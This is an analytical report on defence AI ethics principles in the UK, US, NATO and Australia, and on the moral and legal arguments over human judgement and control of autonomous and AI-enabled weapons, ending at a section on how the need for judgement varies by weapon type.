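# Human judgement over AI-enabled weapons: what defence ethics principles require and whether they constrain design

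## What defence AI principles require and which weapons they cover

Defence AI principles are short public statements in which a government or an alliance says how its armed forces should develop and use AI. The United States adopted a set in February 2020, NATO in October 2021, the United Kingdom in June 2022 and Australia in March 2026. The sets differ in length and wording, but all of them make people responsible for AI-enabled systems and call for some degree of human understanding of them. The principles are not laws. They supplement international humanitarian law, the body of rules that protects civilians and limits how states fight, which armed forces already had to obey.

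Governments may sincerely endorse defence AI principles without changing what engineers build. To determine whether the principles have changed weapon design, we need to know what they require, which weapons they cover, and what would count as a change.

### The British principles

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022) lists five principles: human-centricity, responsibility, understanding, bias and harm mitigation, and reliability. The ministry developed them over 18 months with the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a government body, and consulted more than 100 experts. The principles apply to everything from targeting software to office administration.

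Human-centricity obliges the ministry to assess a system's good and bad effects on people, including the targets of military action, over the system's whole life. Bias and harm mitigation obliges whoever is responsible for a system to reduce unintended bias and harm, including when the system learns or is put to a new use. Reliability means that a system must demonstrably work as expected and resist interference. These three principles would also be familiar in a hospital or a bank, but responsibility and understanding matter most for weapons.

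Under the responsibility principle, the ministry must establish which humans are responsible for AI-enabled systems, ensure "accountability for their outcomes", and define the means of human control from development to disposal. The level of control may vary with context, but "the ability to exercise human judgement over their outcomes is essential". Nobody may deploy a system without clear lines of responsibility. The duty holder, the official who formally carries the risk, should not accept that position unless satisfied that he or she can exercise control in proportion to the risks, which is the closest any of the five principles comes to a veto.

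The understanding principle states that "AI-enabled systems, and their outputs, must be appropriately understood by relevant individuals". Its headline also requires the mechanisms that enable this understanding to be "an explicit part of system design", and is the only one of the five to mention design. The words "appropriately" and "relevant" soften the requirement for understanding. The ministry also concedes that some machine-learning systems are hard to explain in full, and asks only that its people can audit "either the systems or their outputs" to the satisfaction of those accountable. A system whose inner workings nobody can explain may therefore comply if people can audit its outputs.

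The ministry wants accountability for outcomes but understanding only of systems and their outputs. Suppose a recognition program labels a lorry as a rocket launcher, and a missile then destroys the lorry, killing the driver and two people walking past. The label is the output, and the deaths are the outcome. To understand the output, an operator needs to know what data the program was trained on, and how often and in what conditions it makes mistakes. To judge the outcome, the operator also needs to know who is in the lorry, who is near it, how accurate the missile is, and whether any of this will have changed by the time it lands. A designer could therefore meet the understanding principle with an excellent display of outputs, without helping the operator judge the outcome for which someone will be held accountable. This gap is not necessarily a drafting error, since commanders have always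 answered for results they could not fully foresee, but the principles contain no guidance for engineers on how to close it.

The ministry intends to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI, and to explore ambitious options instead of using the principles to reject them early. It accepts that some may prove impossible to deliver safely and responsibly, but a project team that learns this late will probably have already made its main design choices.

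### The American, NATO and Australian sets

The US Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts 5 Principles of Artificial Intelligence Ethics* lists five principles: responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable. NATO has six, including lawfulness as a separate principle, and has since adopted them as its baseline for autonomous systems. The Australian Department of Defence's *Policy Settings for Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2026) has five, along with rules on who is accountable for a system at each stage of its life.

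| Set | What people answer for | What must be open to understanding | Provision for stopping a system |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Defense, 2020 | Development, deployment and use | The technology, how developers made it and how units operate it | Ability to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways |
| NATO, 2021 | "Clear human responsibility", without naming for what | AI applications, "appropriately" | Steps such as disengagement or deactivation |
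| UK Ministry of Defence, 2022 | Outcomes | Systems and their outputs | None by name; the means of human control must be clear |
| Australian Department of Defence, 2026 | All outcomes, each attributable to an identifiable official | How inputs relate to outputs | None by name; provision for the risk of failure |

The American principles do not mention outcomes. The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles*, the independent advisory committee's recommendations on which the department based its text, would have kept human beings responsible for the "development, deployment, use, and outcomes" of AI systems. The department dropped "outcomes" and kept the other three terms. Its announcement gives no reason. One could defend the cut on the ground that officials control how they use a system but not everything that follows. Even so, the American wording is weaker than the British on outcomes,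 which matter most to the people the weapon is used against.

The American and NATO principles, however, both call in effect for an off switch, which an engineer can build and a tester can check. The British and Australian principles contain nothing so specific about stopping a system.

Australia goes furthest in identifying who is accountable. An Accountable Officer answers for a system at each stage, staff must document every transfer of accountability, and nobody can transfer it to a technology. Yet identifying an official does not ensure that the official had any real means of judging. An article on The Cove, the Australian Army's site for professional discussion, notes that the 2026 policy sets out principles but does not yet define the operational standard for a commander who receives a target recommendation from software.

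### Where a person can stand

Armed forces often divide an attack into six steps: detecting a possible target (find), establishing what and where it is (fix), following it (track), choosing a weapon and weighing the likely harm to civilians (target), firing (engage), and examining the result (assess). Software can take over part or all of a step, and the person's remaining role is usually described in terms of "the loop".

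A weapon with a person in the loop cannot attack until somebody approves the target. A weapon with a person on the loop attacks unless somebody stops it. A weapon with a person out of the loop operates without anyone intervening once it is active.

The Pentagon has its own three categories, and Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* roughly matches the first two to the loop terms. A semi-autonomous weapon engages only targets or target groups that a person has selected (in the loop). An operator-supervised autonomous weapon selects and engages targets itself while a person watches and can stop it (on the loop). An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The supervised weapon is strictly a subtype of autonomous weapon, because the 2012 definition that the Defense Innovation Board quotes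 counts a weapon as autonomous even if an operator can override it.

These categories come from Directive 3000.09, the American policy on autonomy in weapons, which the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* dates to November 2012. The Defense Department reissued it in January 2023, and the definitions here come from that version. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 ordered another update, according to DefenseScoop's *Lawmaker questions Pentagon's plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026).

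Whether a weapon counts as autonomous or semi-autonomous depends as much on what it is permitted to do as on its hardware. The American company Anduril markets its Altius drones as having an operator on the loop, and Just Security describes them as able to carry out a whole mission alone. But Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator must make the final decision on whether to engage. If so, a drone capable of autonomous operation is being used as a semi-autonomous weapon. If only a software setting enforces that requirement, a later user might remove it without changing the drone's hardware.

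Human judgement here means a person's own assessment, made with relevant information and time, of whether a use of force is lawful and right. Human control means a person's ability to determine or change what a weapon does, through its design, through limits set before launch, or through intervention afterwards. A person can have either without the other, so knowing their position in relation to a weapon does not show whether they exercise judgement. For example, a sailor with a stop button, a blank screen and two seconds to act can stop the weapon but has no basis for deciding whether to. A lawyer who realises after a missile has been launched that the target building is a school has judged correctly but cannot change what the missile does.

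The American standard requires weapons to allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment". According to Just Security, American diplomats at the United Nations described the phrase in 2016 as deliberately flexible, because the right level changes with the setting. The British standard requires context-appropriate human involvement for weapons that identify, select and attack targets. The UK Ministry of Defence accepts either real-time supervision or control through limits set in advance as such involvement.

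British policy thus holds that human judgement over outcomes is essential, but that a person does not always have to watch the weapon. These positions are consistent only if a person can sometimes judge an attack before knowing the particular target. That seems plausible for a gun that shoots at missiles over open sea, but much less so for a drone that hunts lorries near a town.

### Five types of system

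Principles for AI and rules for autonomous weapons do not cover exactly the same systems. The Defense Innovation Board stressed that AI and autonomy are different: some autonomous systems use no AI, and Directive 3000.09 addresses neither AI as such nor AI unrelated to weapons. An old automatic gun may fall under the directive but outside the principles. The principles clearly cover software that only recommends targets, but it is much less clear whether the directive does. The five types below differ in which of the two covers them, and a person makes the last decision at a different point in each.

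A fire-and-forget missile guides itself after launch. In the simplest case, the gunner picks out a vehicle, locks the missile's seeker on to it and fires. The last human decision comes shortly before impact and concerns one object the gunner can see. Other missiles search for their target when they arrive, so the person who launches them chooses only a group or an area, and the scene has more time to change before impact.

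Close-in defences such as Phalanx, a radar-directed gun on warships, defend against missiles that arrive too fast for anyone to approve each shot. Once the crew switches on the automatic mode, the gun detects, tracks and fires without further approval, and a person can only stop it. The UK Ministry of Defence uses a similar case to argue against compulsory real-time supervision, saying that a ship attacked with hypersonic weapons may need defences that open fire faster than a human could react.

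Loitering munitions fly over an area until a target appears, then dive into it. Many attack drones also have terminal guidance, software that steers the last stretch of the flight. The time between the last human decision and impact varies more for these weapons than for any other type. Operators of earlier versions of the American Switchblade 600 mostly flew it themselves and gave up control only for the final dive, so they made their last decision moments before impact, about a specific target they had picked. Israel's Harpy has been able to detect and destroy radar transmitters on its own since the early 1990s. Its crew makes the last decision at launch, when they choose a kind of target and an area. Just Security also cites Russia's V2U, deployed in February 2025, which can reportedly choose and attack targets without an operator, though this description comes from Ukrainian intelligence,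 which is not a neutral source.

A decision-support system finds, ranks or recommends targets but does not fire weapons. This type appears easiest to reconcile with the principles because a person approves every strike. The scenario on The Cove shows how limited that approval can be. At 0247 a commander receives a recommendation from an ally's model, with a confidence score of 0.94. Intelligence staff whom the commander has never met have spent sixteen hours building up the target's pattern of life. The commander has ninety seconds to authorise the strike, including thirty for the legal officer's advice. The commander gives the final approval, but the software and the distant staff have already determined which target is presented and why.

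Groups of cooperating drones divide searching and striking among themselves, often under one operator. That operator may approve each target, or may approve only the group's task and decide nothing afterwards. Just Security gives the example of a brigade that sends a swarm against a particular formation of enemy tanks, which reconnaissance spotted twenty minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered for cover. The swarm looks semi-autonomous because a person selected the target group, but that group no longer exists, so it is unclear whether the drones may hunt the tanks one by one.

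### Four grades of effect on design

A scale makes it easier to judge whether a principle constrains design. The four-grade scale used here was devised for this report, and the examples are invented. Suppose a ministry with a principle of human responsibility is buying a small attack drone that recognises vehicles.

1. Only wording changed. The project team adds a paragraph to the requirements document affirming human responsibility. The drone, the training and the approvals stay as they were.
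2. A procedure added. A named officer must now sign for each deployment, and operators take a course on the drone's known errors. The drone itself is the same.
3. A design changed. Engineers rebuild the control screen to show the image behind each identification, and alter the drone so that it breaks off its attack if the radio link fails before the operator confirms the target.
4. An option refused. The supplier offers a version that goes on searching for vehicles after it loses the link. It performs well in trials, and the ministry declines it because nobody could judge the attacks.

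A change receives its grade only if the principle helped to cause it. Safety engineers might require the same behaviour after a lost link only because the recognition software is unreliable, and Just Security notes that limits on autonomy often result from technical shortcomings. Causation is the hardest part to establish because few programmes publish their reasons. A restriction that the user can switch off counts as a procedure, even if it is built into the software. The grades measure how much a principle changed the weapon itself, not how much good it did, and a strict checklist might spare more civilians than a new screen.

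### How a sincere principle can change nothing

CDEI helped to write the British principles. In *Enabling the responsible use of AI in defence* (2022), published on the same day as the principles, it said that principles, policy and governance are "not enough to ensure ethical outcomes" unless the whole organisation puts them into practice.

Defence AI principles can fail to change a weapon's design because they overlap with existing requirements. The British, American and NATO drafters all presented their principles as building on existing legal and ethical commitments. If the law of armed conflict, safety regulation and ordinary good engineering already require a feature, a principle that also requires it makes no difference to the weapon, even if officials fully believe in it.

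Flexible wording is another problem. There is a good reason to use "appropriate", since one fixed rule could hardly suit both a ship's gun and a program that ranks targets. But a team that has already settled on a design can usually find a sense in which its level of judgement or understanding is appropriate. Teams will tend to interpret the word to fit what they have built unless someone outside the team has the authority to disagree.

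Applying principles also takes staff and binding orders. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive for the US Congress, published a survey of officials on ten Pentagon AI projects about six responsible-AI tenets. A 2021 memo had set out the tenets, which grew out of the earlier ethical principles. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) recounts that most projects had taken at least first steps to apply the tenets, and that some were at an early stage. But officials on four of the ten said their project's requirements were not aligned with the tenets. The office that helps teach the guidelines had authority to hire ten people and had filled three posts by February. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, said that people building the tools understood the tenets to be important. She also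 pointed out that the tenets rest on a memo, which lacks the force of a department instruction.

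## Moral and legal arguments that a person must judge the use of force

British policy treats human judgement over outcomes as essential, and the American directive requires weapons to allow it. Four arguments could justify such rules. They concern who answers for a wrongful death, what an attacker owes to the people he kills, what the law of war requires, and whether people restrain violence in ways that machines cannot. Some of these arguments require judgement at every strike, others only at launch or when officials design and authorise the weapon, and engineers would have to build a different weapon to meet each requirement.

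### Responsibility

In *Killer Robots* (2007), the philosopher Robert Sparrow asked whom we should hold responsible when an autonomous weapon commits an atrocity that we would normally call a war crime.

1. A war is just only if someone can justly bear responsibility for the deaths that occur in it.
2. When an autonomous weapon causes the deaths, the candidates are the people who designed or programmed it, the officer who ordered its use, and the machine.
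3. None of these can justly bear the responsibility.
4. It is therefore unethical to use autonomous weapons in war.

The argument depends on ruling out the programmers, the officer and the machine as targets of blame or punishment. The programmers built the machine to make its own choices, so it seems unfair to blame them for one they neither made nor foresaw. The officer sent the weapon out but did not pick the target. The machine did pick it, but punishing a machine seems pointless. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* calls this the "no appropriate subject of punishment" objection. The problem is usually called a responsibility gap, meaning that a machine causes a wrong and nobody can fairly be held responsible for it.

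One reply is that commanders already answer for weapons they cannot steer after launch. An officer who shells a village cannot call the shells back, but no court would excuse him for that reason. He answers for the decision to fire, given what he knew and should have known. Marcus Schulzke's *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility* argues that the military chain of command can resolve the problem of who is responsible, because it already spreads responsibility among many people. Patrick Taylor Smith similarly proposes treating responsibility for what AI systems bring about as collective, in the essay collection *Ethical challenges in AI-enhanced military operations* (Lucas, Syse and colleagues, 2023).

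The comparison with shells is good but imperfect. A shell lands roughly where the gunner aims it, so the officer knows in advance what he is choosing to hit. A drone that searches for vehicles strikes whatever its software identifies as one, and the officer can predict its targets only if somebody has tested the software in similar conditions. If he knew that it often mistook lorries for rocket launchers and sent it anyway, he was reckless and is responsible for the result. If nobody tested it, the people who approved it are to blame. There is a responsibility gap only when everyone took proper care and the weapon still did something that nobody had reason to expect. This also happens with ordinary weapons. When a well-maintained missile goes astray because of a hidden fault, we call it an accident, and few people conclude that nobody may use missiles. If Sparrow's requirement covers every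 death, it rules out many ordinary weapons as well as autonomous ones.

*No Such Thing as Killer Robots*, a paper in the Journal of Applied Philosophy, objects that the argument rests on an incoherent assumption. The machine must make its own decisions, as a disobedient sergeant does, for the officer to escape responsibility, yet its decisions must be something less than that for the machine to escape responsibility too. Software that compares sensor readings with a stored profile does not decide anything in the sense that would relieve the officer who launched it of responsibility.

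Champagne and Tonkens (2015), in *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, propose closing any remaining gap by agreement. An officer would accept responsibility for the machine's future actions in exchange for a prestigious post, even if nothing else linked the officer to those actions. This would certainly identify someone to hold responsible, but it is much less clear that it would be fair. Christian Enemark, in *Human-AI Interaction in the Operation of Weapon Systems*, written evidence to a British parliamentary committee in 2023, warns against making a "predesignated scapegoat" of a person who clearly could not understand what the AI was doing or intervene in it. He adds that the true source of the wrong would remain unknown and uncorrected.

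Sparrow's argument therefore supports a narrower rule than a ban on autonomous weapons. Under this rule, nobody should send out a weapon unless some identifiable person understands its behaviour well enough to be fairly held responsible for it. That person has to exercise judgement when authorising the weapon and again at launch, because how much its known errors matter depends on where it will be used. The rule does not require anyone to approve each strike, but it would oblige a ministry to reject a weapon so unpredictable that no officer could reasonably be held responsible for it. Rejection is the strongest of the four grades of effect on design.

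### Dignity

Some critics hold that every person, even a lawful target, is entitled to have another human being recognise the value of his life before taking it. A machine cannot recognise the value of anything, they argue, so a machine that selects and kills a person wrongs him, even if it kills only enemy soldiers and an officer is ready to answer for every death. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) lists this as one of three main objections to autonomous weapons and names the Holy See among those who have made it.

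Of the four arguments, the dignity argument demands the most of the person at the moment of attack. The philosopher Jovana Davidovic (2023) notes in *On the purpose of meaningful human control of AI* that dignity, on most accounts, requires a human to be the final link in the chain that leads to a death. An officer who approved the weapon a month earlier, or launched it an hour earlier, would not meet that requirement.

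If killing people without regard for them violates their dignity, then much of modern warfare violates it, not just the use of autonomous weapons. An artillery crew fires at a map reference and never learns who was there. A mine kills whoever steps on it, perhaps years after a soldier laid it.

Leonard Kahn makes a more general form of this reply in the collection that Lucas and colleagues edited. He argues that "prohibitionists", his term for those who would ban autonomous weapons on grounds of dignity, need to find a property that all autonomous weapons have, that no other weapons have, and that always offends against dignity. Kahn says they have struggled to agree on one. Indifference to the victim fails because artillery shells share it. Selecting a target without human involvement does distinguish autonomous weapons, but it does not always offend against dignity, since a ship's gun can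 select an incoming missile without offending anyone's.

A prohibitionist could narrow the objection to weapons that select people. On this view, the gunner at least chose to attack a place, while the machine sorts people by whether they match a pattern. Many people find that repugnant, but it is hard to say why dying because one matched a profile is worse than dying because one stood at a map reference, since nobody considered the individual in either case. Sparrow himself later argued in *Robots and respect* (2016) that there is an ethical case for autonomous targeting in at least some specific settings.

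Kahn proposes restricting autonomous weapons instead of banning them. He holds that an attack in a just war respects dignity if it is militarily necessary, distinguishes combatants from non-combatants, does not target non-combatants, and minimises incidental harm to them. The weapon must act as a responsible combatant would, and Kahn leaves open whether any weapon can. This standard is workable, but it concerns only how the weapon behaves. It does not answer the prohibitionist's complaint that nobody had any regard for the victim, because a weapon could meet the standard perfectly without anybody having thought about the people it killed.

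The dignity argument has no force against weapons that attack only missiles or unmanned radars. It has some force against weapons that select people as targets, and for those it requires human judgement at every strike. Its defenders have not derived the moral intuition behind it from anything more basic, so a reader who lacks that intuition has little reason to accept the conclusion. A reader who shares it should also be uneasy about some weapons with a person in the loop, because an operator who glances at a name on a list and approves it shows the person named about as much regard as an artillery crew would.

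Richard Dean, in the same collection, discusses the revulsion many people feel towards these weapons and whether developers owe respect to such attitudes. If they do, the revulsion would be a reason for caution even if it had no good philosophical basis. This argument also depends on what the public thinks, so it needs survey evidence.

### The law of distinction and proportionality

Two rules of international humanitarian law seem to require a person's judgement. Distinction forbids attacks on civilians and civilian objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the civilian harm the attacker expects would be excessive in relation to the military advantage. Article 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, also obliges the people who plan or order an attack to do everything feasible to check that its target is a military objective.

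1. An attacker must establish what the target is and weigh the expected civilian harm against the advantage.
2. Both tasks call for evaluations of context and value that nobody can reduce to a formula.
3. Only people can make such evaluations.
4. A person must therefore make them for every attack.

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, accepts that machines may carry out certain technical tasks but holds that people must decide whether an attack is lawful. Since nobody intervenes once an autonomous weapon is active, the ICRC concludes that the user must assess, at activation, the legality of every possible strike across the whole area and period of operation. The legal scholars Eliav Lieblich and Eyal Benvenisti go further, arguing that autonomous weapons are unlawful because they cannot exercise the discretion that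 the law demands.

*Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Aurel Sari, 2026) gives the most detailed reply. It divides verification into four tasks. The attacker gathers information, assesses its reliability, decides whether the potential target is legally a military objective, and confirms that the thing about to be hit is that target. Sari calls the last task individuation.

The ICRC's difficulty is individuation, the need to verify each particular target. Article 57 refers to "the objectives to be attacked", which Sari takes to mean particular people and objects. Knowing that rocket launchers as a class are military objectives does not show that a particular vehicle is a rocket launcher and not a lorry. Appeal judges reasoned in the same way in the case of Dragomir Milošević, a Bosnian Serb general. They refused to treat attacks as lawful because of the character of the zones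 in which they took place, and insisted on examining specific incidents. A person who launches a weapon to search for its own targets has no particular target to examine at that point, so verification cannot be complete at launch.

Sari argues that this leaves only two consistent positions. Either every autonomous weapon is unlawful, as Lieblich and Benvenisti hold, or a machine may carry out part of the verification. The ICRC and most states reject the first position, so in his view they should accept the second. He finds nothing in the text against it, since Article 57 imposes the duty on people without specifying the instruments they may use. He says that even the rule that an attacker must treat a person whose status is in doubt as a civilian does not require the doubt to be a human's. A weapon that holds fire whenever its confidence falls below a set level gives effect to the rule.

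Sari uses two Israeli weapons to illustrate how people and machines divide the work. The Harpy compares each radar signal it detects with a library of hostile radars, attacks if it finds a match, and aborts if the radar stops transmitting. People decide beforehand which radars are lawful targets and how close a match must be, and the weapon confirms its target by the same feature that defines the category. Sari considers its share of verification modest. The SPICE-250 is a guided bomb that recognises targets by their appearance. Its operator normally assigns each bomb a target, but Sari imagines a similar weapon that searches an area for air-defence vehicles and artillery, ranks what it finds and divides its attacks among them. This weapon would rely on learned visual features that are only proxies for the legally relevant ones, so its verification would be only as good as the match between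 the two.

A confidence threshold is also harder to set than Sari's argument might suggest. He reports that national standards differ. The British manual gives the target the benefit of the doubt only where the doubt is substantial, Norway's permits an attack if the target is more likely than not lawful, France and Spain require "reasonable certainty", and the United States requires an honest belief that goes beyond speculation. He thinks no fixed threshold is right, because the certainty required depends on the military advantage and the risk of a mistake, so an engineer who has to set a number cannot take it from the law. The weapon's confidence score also measures how well an object fits the target profile, not whether that profile suits the place and time of the attack.

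Proportionality creates a larger difficulty, which Sari acknowledges. Nobody can weigh the civilian harm from an attack without knowing what the target is and what surrounds it. If the machine chooses the target, this weighing can happen only after launch. Sari sees three ways to manage this. The weapon can send its sensor information to a person who makes the assessment, which slows the attack. It can make the assessment itself, though he reports near-universal agreement that current AI cannot do so adequately. Or its makers can program it to break off whenever civilians or civilian objects may be at risk, which makes it much less useful. Even the Harpy has this problem, because, as Enemark complains, it apparently cannot call off an attack when people unexpectedly come near the radar. Such an attack could satisfy the duty to verify the target, because the weapon identified the radar correctly,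 and still kill passers-by without anyone having weighed the harm to them.

Sari also accepts that the duty to do everything feasible sometimes requires a person. If people can feasibly verify a target more reliably than the machine can, the attacker must involve them, other things being equal. If involving them would take so long that the military advantage disappeared, the law may permit the machine to do all four tasks, provided it can do them well enough.

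Sari is one scholar, and the ICRC's contrary reading carries weight with many governments, but his reading fits the legal text better. The legal argument fails as a claim that the law reserves every evaluation to people, though it is stronger as a claim about present machines. A person must always decide before launch which kinds of target are lawful and whether the weapon can recognise them well enough. The law requires a person's judgement at the time of the strike only when that judgement is feasible and more reliable than the machine's, or when civilians may be at risk and the weapon can neither weigh the harm nor call off the attack. These conditions cover many attacks on land but few interceptions of incoming missiles at sea.

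### Human restraint

According to Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, the philosopher Peter Asaro holds that an operator must make a "near-time decision" to begin each attack. Enemark argues for keeping people in the decision because they have moral capacities that machines lack. These capacities sometimes prevent wrongful killing, he argues, and removing people would remove that restraint.

Enemark first argues that a camera may recognise a rifle, and software may treat the person carrying it as a target, but neither can judge what kind of person is carrying it and why. Nor can a military aim be weighed against a life by calculation, because the two have no common unit. People can also see that a rule is wrong in the circumstances and refuse to follow it, even at some danger to themselves. They sometimes spare an enemy whom the rules allow them to kill. A machine that followed every rule faultlessly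 would never show such mercy, which Enemark calls a loss of moral opportunity.

A further argument is that large crimes have usually needed many willing participants. A commander who wants a village destroyed must find soldiers who will do it, and some may refuse. If one officer can give the same order to a hundred drones, the attack no longer depends on soldiers who could refuse.

The reply is that people have an appalling record. Soldiers kill prisoners out of anger and shoot at cars out of fear, and whole units have committed massacres with few refusals. A machine feels neither anger nor fear, which is one reason given for thinking that autonomous weapons might produce better outcomes.

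Enemark argues that even if machines committed fewer wrongs in each incident, they might speed up attack and defence beyond human comprehension, so that conflicts escalate and the world suffers more violence overall. This argument is important but speculative, and Enemark acknowledges that claims about future outcomes are hard to substantiate. He also objects to using human failings as the benchmark, since if soldiers behaved worse in future, we would then have to tolerate worse machines. This objection is weaker, because we could set a fixed standard for machines and still prefer them wherever they do less harm than people.

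He then falls back on the claim that AI cannot be a moral agent at all, whatever its results. Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser similarly argue that no set of rules can capture moral reasoning and that machines cannot act for the right reasons. *No Such Thing as Killer Robots* rejects this argument too. Even if the claim is true, it does not by itself show that a person must make the decision. Landmines and lifeboats do not act for the right reasons either. What matters is whether the people who use the machine have good reasons and whether it serves them.

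Restraining anger and preserving mercy may require different arrangements. Christen, Burri and colleagues (2023), in *Who is controlling whom?*, hold that people should keep moral responsibility for life-and-death decisions, but they also explore the inverse of human control, in which AI controls the humans. A cautious version would give the machine only a veto. A rifle might refuse to fire at a man with his hands up, but a person would still have to make any decision to fire. The soldier could still show mercy, and the veto might prevent some shots fired in anger, but it would fail whenever the machine misread the scene.

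The argument from restraint supports human judgement at every strike if the person can see enough to be moved, has time to think, and is free to refuse. It is weak when an operator sees a coloured symbol on a map and has ten seconds to respond. Asaro would require a person to start every attack, but Enemark thinks the choice between a person in the loop ("green-light" control) and a person on the loop ("red-light" control) depends on the target and the setting.

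### Tracking reasons and tracing responsibility

Campaigners and diplomats often call for "meaningful human control" over weapons. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, complained that engineers and policy-makers had no detailed theory of what the phrase meant, and set out to supply one. They wanted the kind of control that makes it fair to hold a person responsible, which someone who merely presses a button when a light comes on does not have.

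Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven start from John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza's theory of ordinary human action. Under this theory, a person is responsible for an action if the process that led to it was their own and could recognise and respond to strong reasons against it. An agoraphobic who knows he ought to help someone in danger outside but cannot leave the house is not responding to reasons in the right way. A victim of brainwashing may respond to reasons, but through a process that is not really her own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat a weapon as part of the process by which people act, and derive two conditions for human control of it.

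The tracking condition is that the system must respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances. To do so it must first get the facts right, and here they borrow from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. Suppose that an officer relies on a system to find out whether there are children at a target. The system tracks the facts if both of these statements are true:

- If there were children at the target, the system would report them.
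- If there were no children at the target, the system would not report any.

These are claims about what the system would do if the scene were different, so correct answers in past trials are not enough to establish them. The paper gives the example of a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It performed well but relied on the background. Most of the wolves in its training pictures stood in snow, so it would have labelled a husky in snow as a wolf. A program that recognises rocket launchers could make the same kind of mistake if most of the launchers in its training pictures stood in open fields.

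The system must also act on the facts as the relevant people's reasons require. If the officer would not attack with children present, the weapon must not either. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that these reasons can belong to designers, programmers or legislators instead of the operator. A weapon could therefore meet the tracking condition with nobody watching it, if it responded reliably to reasons somebody had built in. They accept that no system will be perfect and that someone must set a reasonable threshold of reliability. They also accept that people may disagree about which reasons matter, and that a weapon under full human control may serve an evil purpose.

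The tracing condition requires a system's actions to be "traceable to a proper moral understanding" on the part of at least one person in the chain of design and use. *Many roads lead to Rome and the Artificial Intelligence only shows me one road*, a study of doctors' attitudes to decision-support software, quotes this condition and borrows the framework it belongs to. The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. The driver may be incapable of responsible action at the moment of the crash, but we trace the crash back to the decision to drink before driving. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to cases involving several people and machines. A pilot whose automatic collision-avoidance system leaves him unable to prevent an accident may be to blame if he failed to check the system beforehand. If he checked it as well as anyone could, responsibility may pass to the designers or the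 maintenance staff.

The two conditions require the person responsible for a system to understand it. The British principles treat responsibility and understanding as separate requirements, so a ministry could satisfy them with an official who answers for the outcome and a technician who understands the output. That arrangement fails the tracing condition if the official has no real grasp of what the system might do. Naming an accountable person adds a procedure, but giving that person enough understanding may mean changing the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that designers must not make it impossible for users to check whether a system will let them do what they ought to do.

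The account is less clear about what to do when knowledge is divided among several people. The programmer may know that the software confuses lorries with launchers after rain, and the commander may know that farmers drive lorries along a certain road on market days. Neither alone can foresee that the weapon will kill a farmer. It does not seem enough for someone at each link in the chain to understand part of the risk. For tracing to work, somebody must bring the two pieces of knowledge together before launch and have the authority to cancel the attack.

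The framework gives the best general reason to think that judgement can sometimes come early. It does not require a person at every strike, but it sets a high standard for doing without one. If the weapon cannot respond to the reasons that are likely to matter after launch, somebody who can must still be able to intervene. *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, a 2025 paper on the same framework, warns that merely involving a person does not make that person effective, particularly when the system works too fast and on too large a scale for anyone to supervise.

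### What human control is for

Much of the disagreement about where to put the person arises because people want human control for different purposes. Davidovic argues that calls for meaningful human control rarely explain its purpose, and that nobody can design it well without knowing that purpose. She distinguishes five purposes: safety and precision, responsibility and accountability, morality and dignity, democratic engagement and consent, and the stability of institutions.

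If the purpose of human involvement is safety, the person belongs wherever he or she reduces mistakes, which may be far from the decision to fire. There is more freedom if the purpose is responsibility. Davidovic thinks that even an arbitrary assignment of responsibility could serve if it is clear, and that the owner of a system might be legally responsible for its failures under strict liability, which requires no proof of fault. Strict liability may be enough to compensate a victim's family, but it would not satisfy the tracing condition and seems a poor basis for sending an officer to prison. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven note that criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity.

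The purpose of involving a person also affects what that person needs to understand. According to Davidovic, an operator whose job is to keep a system safe may need to know only the common ways it fails and when not to trust it. Someone who has to answer for its results needs enough explanation to form a justified belief that using it is right. The British requirement that relevant people "appropriately" understand a system could mean either level of understanding.

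The last purpose Davidovic gives for human control is public trust, which an institution can sometimes gain from the mere appearance of control, even if the person makes no difference to safety. She does not say whether this is a good reason. For a weapon it would be a bad one, since a stop button that nobody can use in time would reassure voters without protecting the people under attack. A ministry that calls human judgement essential without stating its purpose makes it easier to adopt such a token control.

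Philosophical and legal argument can settle some of these questions without a field trial. It can show that a signature does not make it fair to hold the signer responsible, and that no level of accuracy answers an objection about dignity. It can also expose a contradiction, as Sari does by showing that nobody can finish verifying a target the weapon has not yet found. It cannot establish whether operators catch the machine's errors, whether a recognition program responds to launchers or to the fields behind them, or how often soldiers show mercy when they can. It also cannot show whether anyone acted on an argument. Sari's three ways of handling proportionality would produce three very different weapons, and only a programme's records can show which one its engineers built and why.

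## Arguments that the need for human judgement depends on the type of weapon

A rule that a person must judge every strike would apply to both a ship's gun and a list of bombing targets. Critics of a single rule for all weapons argue that machines may make fewer wrongful strikes than people, that some threats arrive too fast for a person to decide, that jamming cuts the link to the operator, and that adversaries will not show the same restraint. Whether these claims are true depends on the weapon.

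### The radar on the school roof

Armed forces have long used weapons that nobody supervises after launch. Michael Horowitz, a University of Pennsylvania professor who oversaw the Pentagon office that rewrote Directive 3000.09, describes one in an interview with Jordan Schneider, *Autonomous Weapons 101 + Dario v Hegseth*. A pilot believes an enemy radar is a lawful target and fires a missile at it. After flying some distance, the missile turns on its seeker, detects a radar and destroys it. Nobody can check after launch whether the radar is on the roof of a school or hospital. Horowitz says such weapons date from the 1980s, and that people generally consider them far better than the area bombing of the Second World War.

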